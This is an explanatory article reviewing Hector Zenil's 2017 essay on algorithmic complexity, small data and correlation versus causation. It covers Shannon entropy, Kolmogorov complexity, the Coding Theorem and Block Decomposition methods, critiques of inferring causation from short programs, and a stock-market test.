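# Hector Zenil's 2017 Essay on Small Data, Correlation and Causation

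## What is the essay, and how did it come to be written?

*Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* is an essay on data analysis by the computer scientist Hector Zenil. He posted the first version in 2013 and published the essay as a book chapter in 2017. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics in which the complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Zenil contrasts this measure with Shannon entropy, the standard statistical measure of information, and argues that entropy represents correlation and program length represents causation. He reasons that any data of interest come from some process, and that a short program that reproduces the data is a guess at what that process was. A short stretch of data may be enough to reveal such a program, which is why the title refers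 to "small data".

Zenil calls the text a review, which is fair, since it contains no new experiment and mostly explains theorems from the 1960s and 1970s and methods that he and several colleagues had already published. Zenil studied mathematics at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and earned two doctorates in France, one in computer science and one in the philosophy of science. When the chapter came out, he held posts at Oxford and in a computational medicine unit at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm.

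### From a talk on markets to a chapter on big data

The essay began as a talk that Zenil gave in June 2012, the month of Alan Turing's centenary, by video link from the University of Sheffield to a Turing colloquium at UNAM called "From computers to life". He posted the first written version to the preprint server arXiv in September 2013, under the title "Turing, Randomness and Economics". It was about markets and did not discuss big data. The essay had its present title by the fifth version, of January 2016.

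Parts of the essay still deal with the older subject. Zenil's first example is the Black–Scholes model of finance, which in its basic form treats price changes as random steps whose typical size never varies. He writes that such models work on an average day but are of limited use in turbulent times, when prices jump far more than the model allows. In the conclusion, he argues that traders erase patterns by exploiting them, which makes prices look random even though people and machines following rules produce them (by Zenil's figure, computers carried out more than 70% of trades). He had tried this idea on market data in 2011 with the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye.

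Zenil's essay is chapter 21 of *Berechenbarkeit der Welt?* (2017), in the part on complexity and information. Wolfgang Pietsch, Jörg Wernecke and Maximilian Ott edited the book to mark the retirement of Klaus Mainzer, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Munich. "Berechenbarkeit" can mean either computability or predictability, and the book's title appears in Zenil's preprint as "Predictability in the world".

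The e-book edited by Pietsch and colleagues appeared on 22 May 2017 and the paperback on 1 June. Zenil posted a ninth version of the essay that July, so the freely available text is later than the printed one. The later text cites at least one paper missing from the printed chapter's reference list, a 2016 paper by Zenil and Narsis Kiani on networks for which entropy measures are misleading.

### The argument over big data

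The new title placed the essay in a dispute that was already several years old. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, published "The End of Theory". He argued that with enough data, scientists could stop looking for models and mechanisms, because correlation would be enough. In *On Big Data*, Mazzocchi separates two claims in this position, that data can be interpreted without theory and that correlation takes precedence over causation. Mazzocchi examines both critically and values big-data methods as aids to discovery.

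Few philosophers accepted the strong version. The philosophers Canali and Ratti say that the early ideas were somewhat naive and that their field has mostly rejected them, but that the value of quantity alone is still debated because data science tools seem to improve as they train on more data. In *Big Data* (2021), Pietsch, the co-editor of the Mainzer volume, was still discussing whether correlation replaces causation. The Mainzer volume contains a range of views. Its first chapter after the introduction is by Peter Norvig of Google, a well-known defender of statistical models of language. In the next, *Big Data* (2017), Rieder and Simon criticize big-data empiricism, call for "epistemic vigilance" and worry about transparency in a society run on opaque algorithms.

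Zenil sides with the critics on mathematical grounds, citing a result by Cristian Calude, who had sat on his doctoral committee, and Giuseppe Longo in "The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data". A spurious correlation is a statistical regularity that reflects no real connection. Calude and Longo proved that such regularities must appear in any large enough data set, whatever the data are about, and that they multiply as the data set grows.

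One of the theorems behind their argument, which Bartel van der Waerden proved in the 1920s, has a small case that can be checked by hand. In the string 01100110, no three evenly spaced positions hold the same symbol. If a ninth symbol is added and it is 0, positions 1, 5 and 9 all hold 0; if it is 1, positions 3, 6 and 9 all hold 1. Every binary string of nine symbols contains such a triple, and longer strings contain longer runs of evenly spaced matches. An analyst who found one might mistake it for a cycle in the data, when the string's length alone guarantees it.

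This result is a good answer to Anderson. More data also contain more accidental connections, so they cannot by themselves separate the real ones from the accidental ones. The result is a weaker argument against statistics in general, because statisticians have long known that testing thousands of pairs of variables will turn up some that match by luck, and they have corrections for it. The result also doesn't show that a search for programs would do better. Zenil needs the contrast between his two measures to show that.

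### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to work out how far one can shorten a message without losing any of it. It is the average number of bits needed per symbol, given the probability of each symbol:

H(X) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th possible symbol, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, the maximum for two symbols. A coin that lands heads three times in four has a lower entropy, about 0.81 bits per toss, because its outcome is easier to guess.

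Zenil illustrates the problem with the string 0101010101. Half its symbols are 0 and half are 1, so its entropy, counted symbol by symbol, is 1 bit. The string 0110001110 looks more like a series of coin tosses, but it also has five of each symbol and an entropy of 1 bit. If the symbols are read in pairs, the first string is 01 repeated five times, so its entropy falls to zero. The second becomes 01, 10, 00, 11, 10, with an entropy of about 1.92 bits out of a possible 2. Entropy therefore distinguishes the strings only if the analyst happens to choose the right block length.

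The natural remedy is to try every block length, which leads to what Zenil calls the entropy rate. He objects that this takes more computing time. For small data, the lack of examples seems a worse problem. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit blocks, and a ten-bit string contains only one of them, so every ten-bit string has zero entropy at that block length. Zenil does state the underlying limitation, that using the formula requires knowing or assuming the probabilities.

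### Algorithmic complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, working separately in the 1960s, arrived at a measure that needs no probabilities and applies to a single object. It starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine is one that can run any program, including a program that imitates any other Turing machine. The algorithmic complexity of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a universal machine U print x and stop:

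K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Zenil gives a four-line program that generates the string 010101… by setting N to 0, printing N, changing N to the other symbol, and going back to the second line. To stop at the right place, the program also needs the string's length, and any number up to a million fits in 20 bits. The complexity of a million symbols of 0101… is therefore the length of the four lines plus about 20 bits. Zenil contrasts this with the string 0110101101101110111001, which seems to have no description much shorter than itself.

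Most strings are like that, as a simple count shows. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20 and only 2,047 programs of 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and this is unlikely to happen by chance. Evenly spaced triples always turn up by chance, but they don't shorten the description. A nine-symbol string has 16 places where such a triple could sit, so specifying one takes 4 bits, while knowing it saves only 2 symbols. Under this measure, a regularity counts only if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves. This is the best reason to think that program length could filter out some spurious patterns that a plain search for matches would report.

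### Why K can only be bounded from above

No procedure can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose an analyst has a 100-bit program that prints a certain string and wants to know whether a shorter one exists. The analyst could run every program of under 100 bits and rule out those that stop after printing something else, but others will still be running a year later. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop, so any of these might yet print the string, and the analyst can never be sure of having found the minimum.

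An upper limit on K(x) is easy to find, because K(x) can be no greater than the length of any program that prints x. File compression provides such limits, since the compressed file and the software that unpacks it together form a program for the original. Further searching can lower the limit but never raise it. An analyst can prove that a string is not random by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one does not prove that the string is random, because a short program may exist that nobody has thought of.

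Zenil argues that K must be uncomputable to be as powerful as it is. Per Martin-Löf proved in 1966 that no computable test can detect every computable regularity, so a measure that detects them all has to be uncomputable. Entropy is computable and must miss some. The argument is correct, but only K itself has this advantage. Any number an analyst obtains comes from a procedure that finishes, and by Martin-Löf's result that procedure must also miss some regularities.

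### The invariance theorem

K also depends on the machine, or in practice on the programming language. A string that takes one line in one language might take ten in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| < c

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities on the two machines. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates from one language to the other, and it does not depend on x. Zenil writes that the different evaluations converge to the same values as data grow. Strictly, the gap need not shrink at all. What shrinks is its share of the total, provided that the complexity itself keeps growing.

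Suppose the translator takes 1,000 bits. For a file whose complexity is a million bits, the choice of language then changes the answer by at most a tenth of one percent. For a string of 20 bits, the theorem allows a difference many times larger than the string, and which of two short strings is simpler may depend on the language. Zenil writes that this dependence on the language is "particularly troublesome for small data", and Kolmogorov had also seen the problem. It is the main technical obstacle for an essay on small data, and the methods Zenil recommends are attempts to get around it.

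### What Zenil attacks

Zenil first criticizes entropy, which he interprets very broadly. He writes that most if not all classical tools of data analysis are special cases of entropy-like functions or have their roots in them, and that such functions tend to produce false positives. He offers no survey to support this, and the history is doubtful, since least-squares regression dates from 1805 and the correlation coefficient from the 1880s, long before Shannon. There is a mathematical link in some cases, but it supports much less than Zenil claims. For two quantities that jointly follow a normal distribution, the correlation coefficient determines their mutual information, which is an entropy-based measure.

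Zenil's second target is the use of ordinary lossless compression to estimate K. Popular compressors look for repeats within a window that slides along the data, so in Zenil's view they approximate the entropy rate rather than K. They also fail on short strings, where the instructions for decompressing take up more space than the content. A gzip file has 18 bytes (144 bits) of header and trailer in addition to its data, so gzip is useless for comparing two ten-bit strings.

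Zenil first names correlation and regression at the very end of the essay, and he apparently added them late in the writing. In one draft he closes by recommending algorithmic information theory as "a viable alternative framework" for data from complex systems. In the later text he urges researchers to abandon "the traditional practice of correlation and regression", which he calls pervasive and often damaging in the natural and social sciences. This is the least supported of his complaints, because he gives no worked example of a regression that misled anyone.

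Zenil does not mention neural networks, deep learning or machine learning of any kind in the essay, although all three were prominent by 2017. He does contrast his methods with statistical machine learning, as well as with entropy, in *Algorithmic Data Analytics*, an undated page on his website. His criticism of language models came years after the essay.

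## Does a short generating program show causation rather than correlation?

Zenil argues in four steps. First, entropy is calculated from features the analyst chooses, so its value depends on how the data are described. Second, some strings look random by this measure even though a short program generates them. Third, no computable measure can detect every such case, so algorithmic complexity, K, is needed. Fourth, a low K means that the data have a generating mechanism, which he equates with "a causal origin as opposed to a random one". The first three steps are reasonably sound after some corrections, but the fourth does not follow from them.

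### Entropy as a way of counting

Zenil describes entropy as a counting function with a logarithm. In a network, an analyst could count all the edges or only the connected ones, and the same network may have high entropy on one count and low entropy on another. Kolmogorov complexity (K) depends less on the choice of description, at least for large objects, because of the invariance theorem.

The comparison is a little unfair to Shannon, whose formula applies to a source with known probabilities and not to a single string. If the analyst knows that the source is a program that always prints the same string, every next symbol has probability 1 and the entropy is zero. Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2017) accept this in *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems*. They write that a simple sequence looks random when measured by entropy if the analyst knows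 neither the probabilities nor that the source is deterministic, which they take to be the usual situation. So the two measures agree once the generator is known, and the practical problem is finding it.

### The Thue–Morse sequence and pi

Zenil's first example is the Thue–Morse sequence. It starts with 0 and grows by appending a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 0, 01, 0110, 01101001, 0110100110010110 and so on. With the symbols numbered from zero, three rules give any of them:

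t₀ = 0, t₂ₙ = tₙ, t₂ₙ₊₁ = 1 − tₙ

For symbol 13, the rules give t₁₃ = 1 − t₆, t₆ = t₃, t₃ = 1 − t₁ and t₁ = 1 − t₀ = 1, so t₃ and t₆ are 0 and t₁₃ is 1. A program for a long stretch of the sequence needs only these rules and the length of the stretch, so K grows very slowly as the stretch gets longer.

Half the symbols are 0 and half are 1, so single symbols have maximum entropy, but longer blocks do not. The second and third rules make the two symbols of each pair opposites, so cutting the sequence into pairs from the start gives only 01 and 10. Each time the block length doubles, there are again only two distinct blocks.

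| Block length | Blocks that occur | Entropy per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 01, 10 | 0.5 bits |
| 4 | 0110, 1001 | 0.25 bits |
| 8 | 01101001, 10010110 | 0.125 bits |

The entropy rate therefore falls to zero. A lecture on the same sequence, in an online course on Complexity Explorer, says that entropy assigns it a large value because the number of different substrings keeps growing. But that number grows slowly. Only 22 of the 256 possible eight-symbol strings appear at any starting position, and 000 and 111 never appear. The sequence is full of statistical regularities, and only an analyst who counts just single symbols would miss them.

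Pi is a much better example. Zenil cites the belief that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits appears as often as every other block of the same length. If so, counting blocks of any length won't reveal a pattern, however much data the analyst has. Yet he mentions a 158-character C program that prints the first 2,400 digits. At eight bits a character, the program takes 1,264 bits, while the digits themselves take nearly 8,000. Zenil and colleagues later used the number 0.123456789101112…, whose digits a program can generate by repeatedly adding one and printing each result. David Champernowne proved in 1933 that this number is normal in base ten, so the example does not depend on an unproven belief.

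If long data has low entropy, it also has low Kolmogorov complexity (K), because a program can give short codes to the common blocks. But data with low K can have high entropy, and for strings as short as ten bits, low entropy does not imply low K.

### Why no computable test finds every regularity

Zenil's third step rests on Martin-Löf's theorem, but he adds an argument that contains a slip. He writes that the possible patterns in a piece of data are uncountably infinite, and the Complexity Explorer lecture contrasts an uncountable number of regularities with a countable number of programs. But Zenil defines a computable regularity as one that a program can test for, and programs can be listed in order of length, so there are only countably many such regularities. If regularities did outnumber programs, most of them would have no program, and K would not detect them either.

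The correct claim is that no program can list all the tests that always finish. If a program could list them as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, we could define a new test that takes a number i, runs Tᵢ on i, and returns the opposite answer. This new test always finishes and disagrees with every test on the list, so the list was incomplete. Zenil's conclusion therefore follows without any claim about uncountable sets.

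### From a short program to a cause

The last step treats "random" and "caused" as opposites. Zenil and colleagues call an incompressible string "random, and thus non-causal". In his talk slides, *Algorithmic Information Dynamics* (2019), Zenil goes further and writes "The lower BDM the more causal", where BDM is his practical estimate of K for longer data.

I would be hard to defend that slogan for an ordinary measuring instrument.

 

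Inferring causation from a short generating program can fail. For example, a thermometer with a broken wire that reports zero all day produces data of very low complexity, while a working one produces irregular readings with a higher K, yet the weather causes only the working one's readings. Coin tosses are a counterexample in the other direction, because the hand, the air and the table cause each result, but the record of a thousand tosses is almost certainly incompressible. A low K is still strong evidence against the hypothesis that something like fair coin tosses produced the data.

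The shortest program that generates the data is not necessarily the real mechanism. *A Computational Approach to Causality*, a chapter of a textbook by Zenil, Narsis Kiani and Jesper Tegnér, illustrates this with a Rube Goldberg cartoon in which a man's soup spoon sets off a long chain of devices that ends by moving his napkin. Someone who saw only the napkin move could not rule out that such a machine had moved it. The chapter also notes that the epicycles of Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the sun-centred models did. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the explanation with the fewest assumptions, gives a reason to favour the simpler mechanism, but that choice may still be wrong.

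Zenil also claims that algorithmic probability, which gives more weight to data with short programs, is "ill-suited to over-fitting". A model over-fits when it captures accidents of the sample that will not recur in new data. He argues that if the data have spurious regularities, the estimate will capture only those and add no further explanations. This protects against needless complication, but a model that captures spurious regularities has over-fitted. Such over-fitting happens easily with small data. An analyst who has seen only 0110 might choose the program "repeat 0110" and predict 0 next, but if the data come from the Thue–Morse sequence, the next digit is 1.

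Zenil later co-wrote a paper on a version of this problem, *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems* (2021), with Felipe Abrahão and four others. In *A simplicity bubble problem and zemblanity in digitally intermediated societies*, Abrahão, Cavassane and colleagues (2023) say a simplicity bubble occurs when a data set deceives a learning algorithm into taking a locally optimal model for the best one overall. They prove that if the randomly generated data are large enough compared with the complexity of the system, then beyond a certain point more formal knowledge cannot make such deception less likely. Zenil had used Calude and Longo's work against statistics, and this result extends that work to learners that look for simple models. It concerns large data sets, so it doesn't refute a method for small ones, but it does show that such learners are not always immune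 to spurious patterns.

### The interventionist objection

A more basic objection is that correlation and causation are relations between variables, such as smoking and cancer, while K in Zenil's examples is a property of a single string. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account, X causes Y if setting X to a different value from outside would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it, because pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm.

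Two machines can print the same string, with the same K, but differ in which symbols depend on which. For example, one machine builds the Thue–Morse sequence by appending swapped copies, as above. Another calculates each symbol from its position alone, printing 1 if the position, written in binary, contains an odd number of 1s. Both print 01101001. If someone changes the second symbol from 1 to 0 as soon as it appears, the first machine copies the change into later symbols and prints 00111100. The second prints 00101001, because it doesn't use earlier symbols to calculate later ones.

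Applying K to two variables at once does not solve the problem. Write K(y | x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces y when it can use x*, the shortest program for x. Then, up to a constant,

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) = K(y) + K(x | y*)

Suppose x consists of 1,000 random bits and y is a copy in which each bit has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Describing x takes about 1,000 bits and describing the errors about 469 more, so the joint complexity of x and y is about 1,469 bits. It is the same if y came first and x is the copy. It is also the same if both are copies of a hidden string, each with an error rate of about 5.3%, since two such copies also disagree in about one place in ten. But if someone flips a bit of x before anything is copied from it, y changes only in the first case.

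### Adding a postulate about mechanisms

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, had already built a theory of causation on K that deals with relations between objects. They start from the information that two strings share:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The shared information is about 531 bits in the copying example. If it is well above zero, they infer that one object influenced the other or that something influenced both. Their algorithmic Markov condition extends the idea to networks of causes. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object should share no further information with anything it does not affect.

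Janzing and Schölkopf also discuss pi. In their example, two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, and it seems that they must have communicated. Then an observer notices that the digits are those of pi. Since a short program produces them, both people could have thought of them separately, and the match is no longer good evidence of a causal link between them. This is almost the reverse of how Zenil uses pi, since he takes its low complexity as pointing to a cause. The questions are different, but Janzing and Schölkopf's is closer to what scientists usually mean by separating causation from correlation.

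The shared information is symmetric, so finding the direction takes a further assumption. Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that nature chooses the cause and the mechanism independently, so that a description of one does not help to shorten a description of the other. For a cause X and an effect Y, the complexity of the joint distribution should then be

K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X))

Their example has a variable X with two equally likely values and a variable Y that follows one of two bell curves, depending on X. Suppose X is a heater that is off or on, and Y is a room temperature that clusters around 18 degrees or 24 degrees, with a standard deviation of one degree. If the heater is the cause, the description is simple: a fair choice between off and on, and a shift of six degrees. If the temperature is the cause, the chance that the heater is on at temperature y must be

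½ (1 + tanh(3(y − 21)))

The threshold of 21 lies exactly midway between the clusters, and the steepness of 3 matches their distance and width. A different threshold or steepness would distort the two bell curves. The supposed mechanism repeats information already in the distribution of its supposed cause, so Janzing and Schölkopf reject this direction.

This answers the symmetry problem, but the answer depends on the postulate and leaves some cases undecided. In the noisy copy, both directions pass because each consists of fair bits and a 10% error rate. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) makes the inference only if exactly one of the two directions is true, which excludes a hidden common cause. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) concedes that nobody can determine a joint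 distribution completely, which makes it hard to give the postulate empirical content.

One could also reply philosophically that if causation is the transmission of information from one thing to another, algorithmic complexity is a natural way to measure how much is transmitted, even for a single event without statistics. The 531 shared bits would then measure the strength of a causal connection. But the number is the same whether x caused y, y caused x, or a common cause produced both, so other evidence is needed to show that x transmitted anything to y, such as knowing which string came first and that nothing influenced both. The question is part of the dispute over big data, in which Wheeler (2018) discusses Anderson's idea that correlation can supersede causation.

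### Zenil's perturbation method

Zenil's own reply is to change the data and see how its complexity changes. Zenil and colleagues begin with a string of 70 bits, 01 repeated 35 times, and flip the bit at position 24. The short program "print 01 35 times" no longer produces the string. A new program has to print 01 eleven times, then 00, then 01 another 23 times, so the complexity rises. For a random string of the same length, the shortest program contains the whole string, and a flip changes one bit of that program but not its length. No flip can make a random string much simpler, because flipping the bit back would recover the original, which would then also have a short program.

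The contrast is smaller than it sounds. In either string, flipping one bit can change K by no more than the length of an instruction to flip a bit plus the 7 bits needed to specify one of 70 positions. That addition is noticeable in a very short program but hardly matters in a long one. In networks, Zenil and colleagues treat changes of up to about the logarithm of an object's size as neutral, and by that standard a single flip in the regular string is close to neutral too.

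Repeated edits can still separate parts of an object. Zenil and colleagues took ten 1s followed by 0101100011 and deleted one digit at a time, each time choosing the deletion that most reduced the estimated complexity. After ten deletions, only 1s remained. Making the opposite choice each time left 1100100011, which matches the random-looking half in eight places out of ten. They accurately say that the method "mostly" extracts each segment. A Complexity Explorer lecture describes the method as extracting the correct substring and calls the deletions a "process of interventions".

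Edits to a finished string are not interventions in Pearl's sense. Anyone who has the original string can work out every edited version of it, so the edits add no information about the world. In the Thue–Morse example, flipping the second symbol of the finished string gives 00101001 whichever machine printed it, and any complexity calculated from the result is also the same. To find out which machine printed the string, someone would have to interfere with the machine while it runs.

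The method is more useful when the data record a whole process that follows a fixed rule. The state of such a system at time t can be described by the rule, the starting state and the number t, so its complexity can grow by no more than about log₂ t. A larger rise suggests that something outside the system has interfered. Zenil and colleagues applied this to cellular automata, grids in which each row follows from the one before by a simple rule. They shuffled the rows and used the effect of removing each one to recover the original order with high accuracy. Accuracy improved as they included more rows. Here the simplest program is probably the mechanism, but only because they chose a closed, deterministic system with a short rule.

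They also tested the method on a gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* and on human cells, and report that the results agree with experimental findings. An edge in a gene network already represents one gene's influence on another, so deleting it on a computer corresponds to an experiment a biologist could perform. The network contains the causal information before the calculation begins, and the method can suggest which genes to disable first. *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* (2019) describes the general approach, by then called algorithmic information dynamics, as measuring how complexity changes under "natural or induced perturbations". Disabling a gene in real cells and comparing them before and after is an intervention, and a change in estimated complexity is one way to measure its effect.

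## How does Zenil propose to learn from small data?

Zenil proposes to run every small Turing machine, count how often they output each short string, and treat the most frequent strings as the simplest. An analyst with a few bits of data can then look up their estimated complexity in a table. For longer data, the analyst cuts the string into short blocks and adds up the blocks' table entries.

One of the two meanings of "small data" here is data too short for ordinary compression. Zenil (2013), in *Turing, Randomness and Economics*, used Mathematica to compress a row of 1s and a list of ten random bits, and both results were 42 characters long. The problem also arose in research by the biologist Zhanna Reznikova, who wanted to show that ants take longer to tell each other about more complicated routes through a maze. Zenil (2020) points out in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic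 Complexity* that the routes were too short for a compressor to rank by complexity.

The other meaning is short pieces taken from a large data set. Zenil compares them to network motifs, small patterns of links that recur in a network and give clues to how the network works. This idea is more ambitious because it only works if the process behind the data leaves traces within a dozen or so symbols.

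### Algorithmic probability and the coding theorem

Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular 10-bit program then has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the combined chance of all the programs that print it:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x

No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total over all strings from exceeding 1. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974, connects this probability to algorithmic complexity:

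K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1)

The O(1) term is an error that stays within the same fixed limit for every x. The easy half of the theorem is that m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), because the shortest program contributes that much to the sum. The harder half is that the longer programs cannot add much more, because a string with many long programs must also have a short one.

Random programs produce regular strings far more often than random typing does, which Zenil illustrates with a monkey at a 50-key typewriter. The monkey's chance of typing the first 2,400 digits of pi is 1 in 50²⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰⁷⁸. If it types at a computer instead, it needs only the 158 characters of a C program that produces those digits, and the chance is 1 in 50¹⁵⁸, or about 1 in 10²⁶⁸. The second chance is still tiny, but it is about 10³⁸⁰⁹ times greater.

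### The Coding Theorem Method

Nobody can calculate m(x) exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate K. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) replaces m(x) with a count over small Turing machines. A machine with two states and two symbols has four instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Eight of the possible instructions write a symbol, move left or right and choose the next state, and two write a symbol and stop. Each of the four instructions therefore has ten options, so there are 10⁴ such machines.

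Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, ran each machine once on a tape of 0s and once on a tape of 1s. A two-state machine that has not stopped after six steps never will, so they could end each run there. Such limits come from the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find how long a machine of a given size can run before it stops. The machine stopped in 6,088 of the 20,000 runs. The CTM value of a string is −log₂ of the fraction of those 6,088 runs that produced it.

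The string 0 has a share of 0.328, or 1.6 bits, because one machine in ten writes a 0 and stops at its first step. The share falls quickly as strings get longer, and the three-bit strings rank in a surprising order.

| String | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 (1.61 bits) | 0.250 (2.00 bits) | 0.205 (2.29 bits) |
| 00 | 0.0834 (3.58 bits) | 0.101 (3.31 bits) | 0.102 (3.29 bits) |
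| 001 | 0.00098 (9.99 bits) | 0.0108 (6.53 bits) | 0.0180 (5.79 bits) |
| 000 | 0.00065 (10.57 bits) | 0.0112 (6.48 bits) | 0.0188 (5.74 bits) |

With two-state machines, 000 comes out as more complex than 001. The difference is tiny, since six runs printed 001 and four printed 000. But Zenil wanted a measure that puts strings like 000 among the least random on any machine, and his illustrative table doesn't do this. The larger tables reverse the order. Delahaye and Zenil write that three-state machines preserve the order of the two-state ones, but in their tables 000 is already less complex than 001 with three states.

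Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, extended the count to five states, and 000 is ahead there too. They stopped each machine after 500 steps because they didn't know the Busy Beaver limit for five states, which an online collaboration proved in 2024 to be 47,176,870 steps. The cutoff probably excluded few machines that would have stopped later, since only 50 in a sample of 12.3 billion stopped between step 500 and step 5,000.

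The four-state and five-state tables agree well. Soler-Toscano and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 over the 1,832 strings that appear in both, although 20 strings moved by 600 places or more. Both tables put 0000000 first among the seven-bit strings and 0001011 in the last group. This is good evidence that the ranking stabilizes as machines of this type gain states, but it can't show that a different type of machine would give the same ranking.

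An analyst can also use the tables for rough forecasts. Four-state machines print 0101010 (18.68 bits) about 2.8 times as often as 0101011 (20.15 bits). An analyst who has seen only 010101 would therefore put the chance that the next symbol is 0 at about 73%, while a count of single symbols would give 50%. The same method gives a wrong forecast for the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts 011010 and continues with 0. Four-state machines print 0110101 more often than 0110100, so the analyst would put the chance of a 1 at about 57%.

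### The Block Decomposition Method

Zenil admits that the computation CTM requires grows as fast as the Busy Beaver function, which eventually outgrows any function a computer can calculate. The five-state count took 18 days on 25 processors, and there are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines. The five-state table includes every string of up to 11 bits, all but two 12-bit strings, and only a fraction of the longer ones.

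The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends the estimates to longer data. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the distinct blocks in a string, and block xᵢ occurs nᵢ times, then

BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ)

Zenil's example is the string 1011110111, in which the block 10111 occurs twice. The block's CTM value in the four-state table is 12.55 bits, so the string has a BDM of 12.55 + 1 = 13.55 bits. Counting the block twice would give 25.10 bits. The lower value is reasonable because a program that can print a block once needs only a little more information to print it again.

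The BDM formula ignores the order of the blocks. The first 64 symbols of the Thue–Morse sequence consist of eight copies of 0110 and eight of 1001. Each block has a CTM value of 9.26 bits, so the BDM is 9.26 + 9.26 + 3 + 3 = 24.52 bits. Shuffling the sixteen blocks at random doesn't change the BDM, although specifying the new order would take up to 14 more bits.

On long data, this can make BDM far too low. A million coin tosses contain about 83,000 blocks of 12 bits, but only 4,096 different blocks are possible, and none has a five-state CTM value much above 30 bits. The BDM is therefore at most about 140,000 bits, while K is almost certainly close to a million. In *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations*, Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) allow for this in their formal bound on K by including a term for the number of ways to arrange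 the blocks, but the BDM formula omits that term.

Overlapping blocks preserve some of the order but count the same symbols many times. Zenil and colleagues give the example of 01 repeated nine times, read through a 12-bit window that moves one place at a time. One block appears four times and another three times, each with a CTM value of 26.99 bits. The total is 57.57 bits for a string of only 18 symbols. BDM values are therefore useful mainly for comparing strings of the same length, and only if the analyst divides them in the same way.

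Zenil also admits that BDM approaches the entropy rate on long data unless someone extends the CTM table. This is a serious problem for his best example, pi. He reports that the BDM of pi is below the maximum and tends to fall. But if pi is normal, its blocks occur about as often as they do in coin tosses. BDM adds up the complexities of small blocks, so its value depends only on which blocks occur and how often. It therefore could not distinguish a long enough stretch of pi from coin tosses, or find the short program that generates pi.

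### Testing "random" against "generated"

Zenil also uses the frequencies to estimate whether a string is random. If the analyst considers a random source and a generating machine equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(random | x) = P(x | random) / (P(x | random) + P(x | generated))

A random source gives each three-bit string a probability of 1/8. In the two-state table, 40 runs printed a three-bit string, and six of those printed 001, so its probability under the machine hypothesis is 6/40, or 0.15. The chance that 001 is random is then 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.15), or about 0.45. Only four runs printed 000, and the same calculation gives 0.56, so according to this table, three identical symbols are more likely to be random than not.

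The four-state table corrects the order but makes the test almost useless for three-bit strings, because the chance of randomness is 0.49 for 000 and 0.50 for 001. The test is more informative for longer strings. For seven bits, the chance is about 0.19 for 0000000 and 0.73 for 0001011.

The result also depends on what "random" means. Soler-Toscano and colleagues argue that the string's length is not fixed in advance and give a random string of length l a probability of 1/2²ˡ. On that assumption, the chance that 000 is random is 0.96 with the two-state table and 0.45 with the four-state table.

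Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, describe acss, a package for the statistical language R that carries out this test. Its function prob_random lets the user set the prior probability that the source is random, which is 0.5 by default. For binary strings, the package uses the five-state table, in which 000 is simpler than 001, so it should give 001 the higher probability of being random.

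The test compares fair coin tosses with a machine chosen at random from all those of a certain size, and most real processes are neither. A biased coin that usually lands on 0 would also produce 0000000 often, and under the test this would count as evidence for a generating machine.

### The stock-market test

In the 2013 version of the essay, Zenil applied the same reasoning to share prices. He wrote 1 for each day a market index rose and 0 for every other day, from January 1990 to January 2010. He then counted how often each short string of rises and falls occurred and compared the ranking with that of strings produced by cellular automata. He preferred cellular automata to Turing machines because cellular automata, like markets, have no halting state.

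For the Dow Jones index, the Spearman rank correlations were 0.28, −0.084, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.51 for strings of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 days. A second figure beside each correlation seems to be the number of strings compared. If so, only the last two correlations are clearly larger than expected by chance, and the 0.51 is based on 59 of the 1,024 possible ten-day strings. Four other indices had correlations between 0.33 and 0.42 at ten days and mostly weaker ones at shorter lengths.

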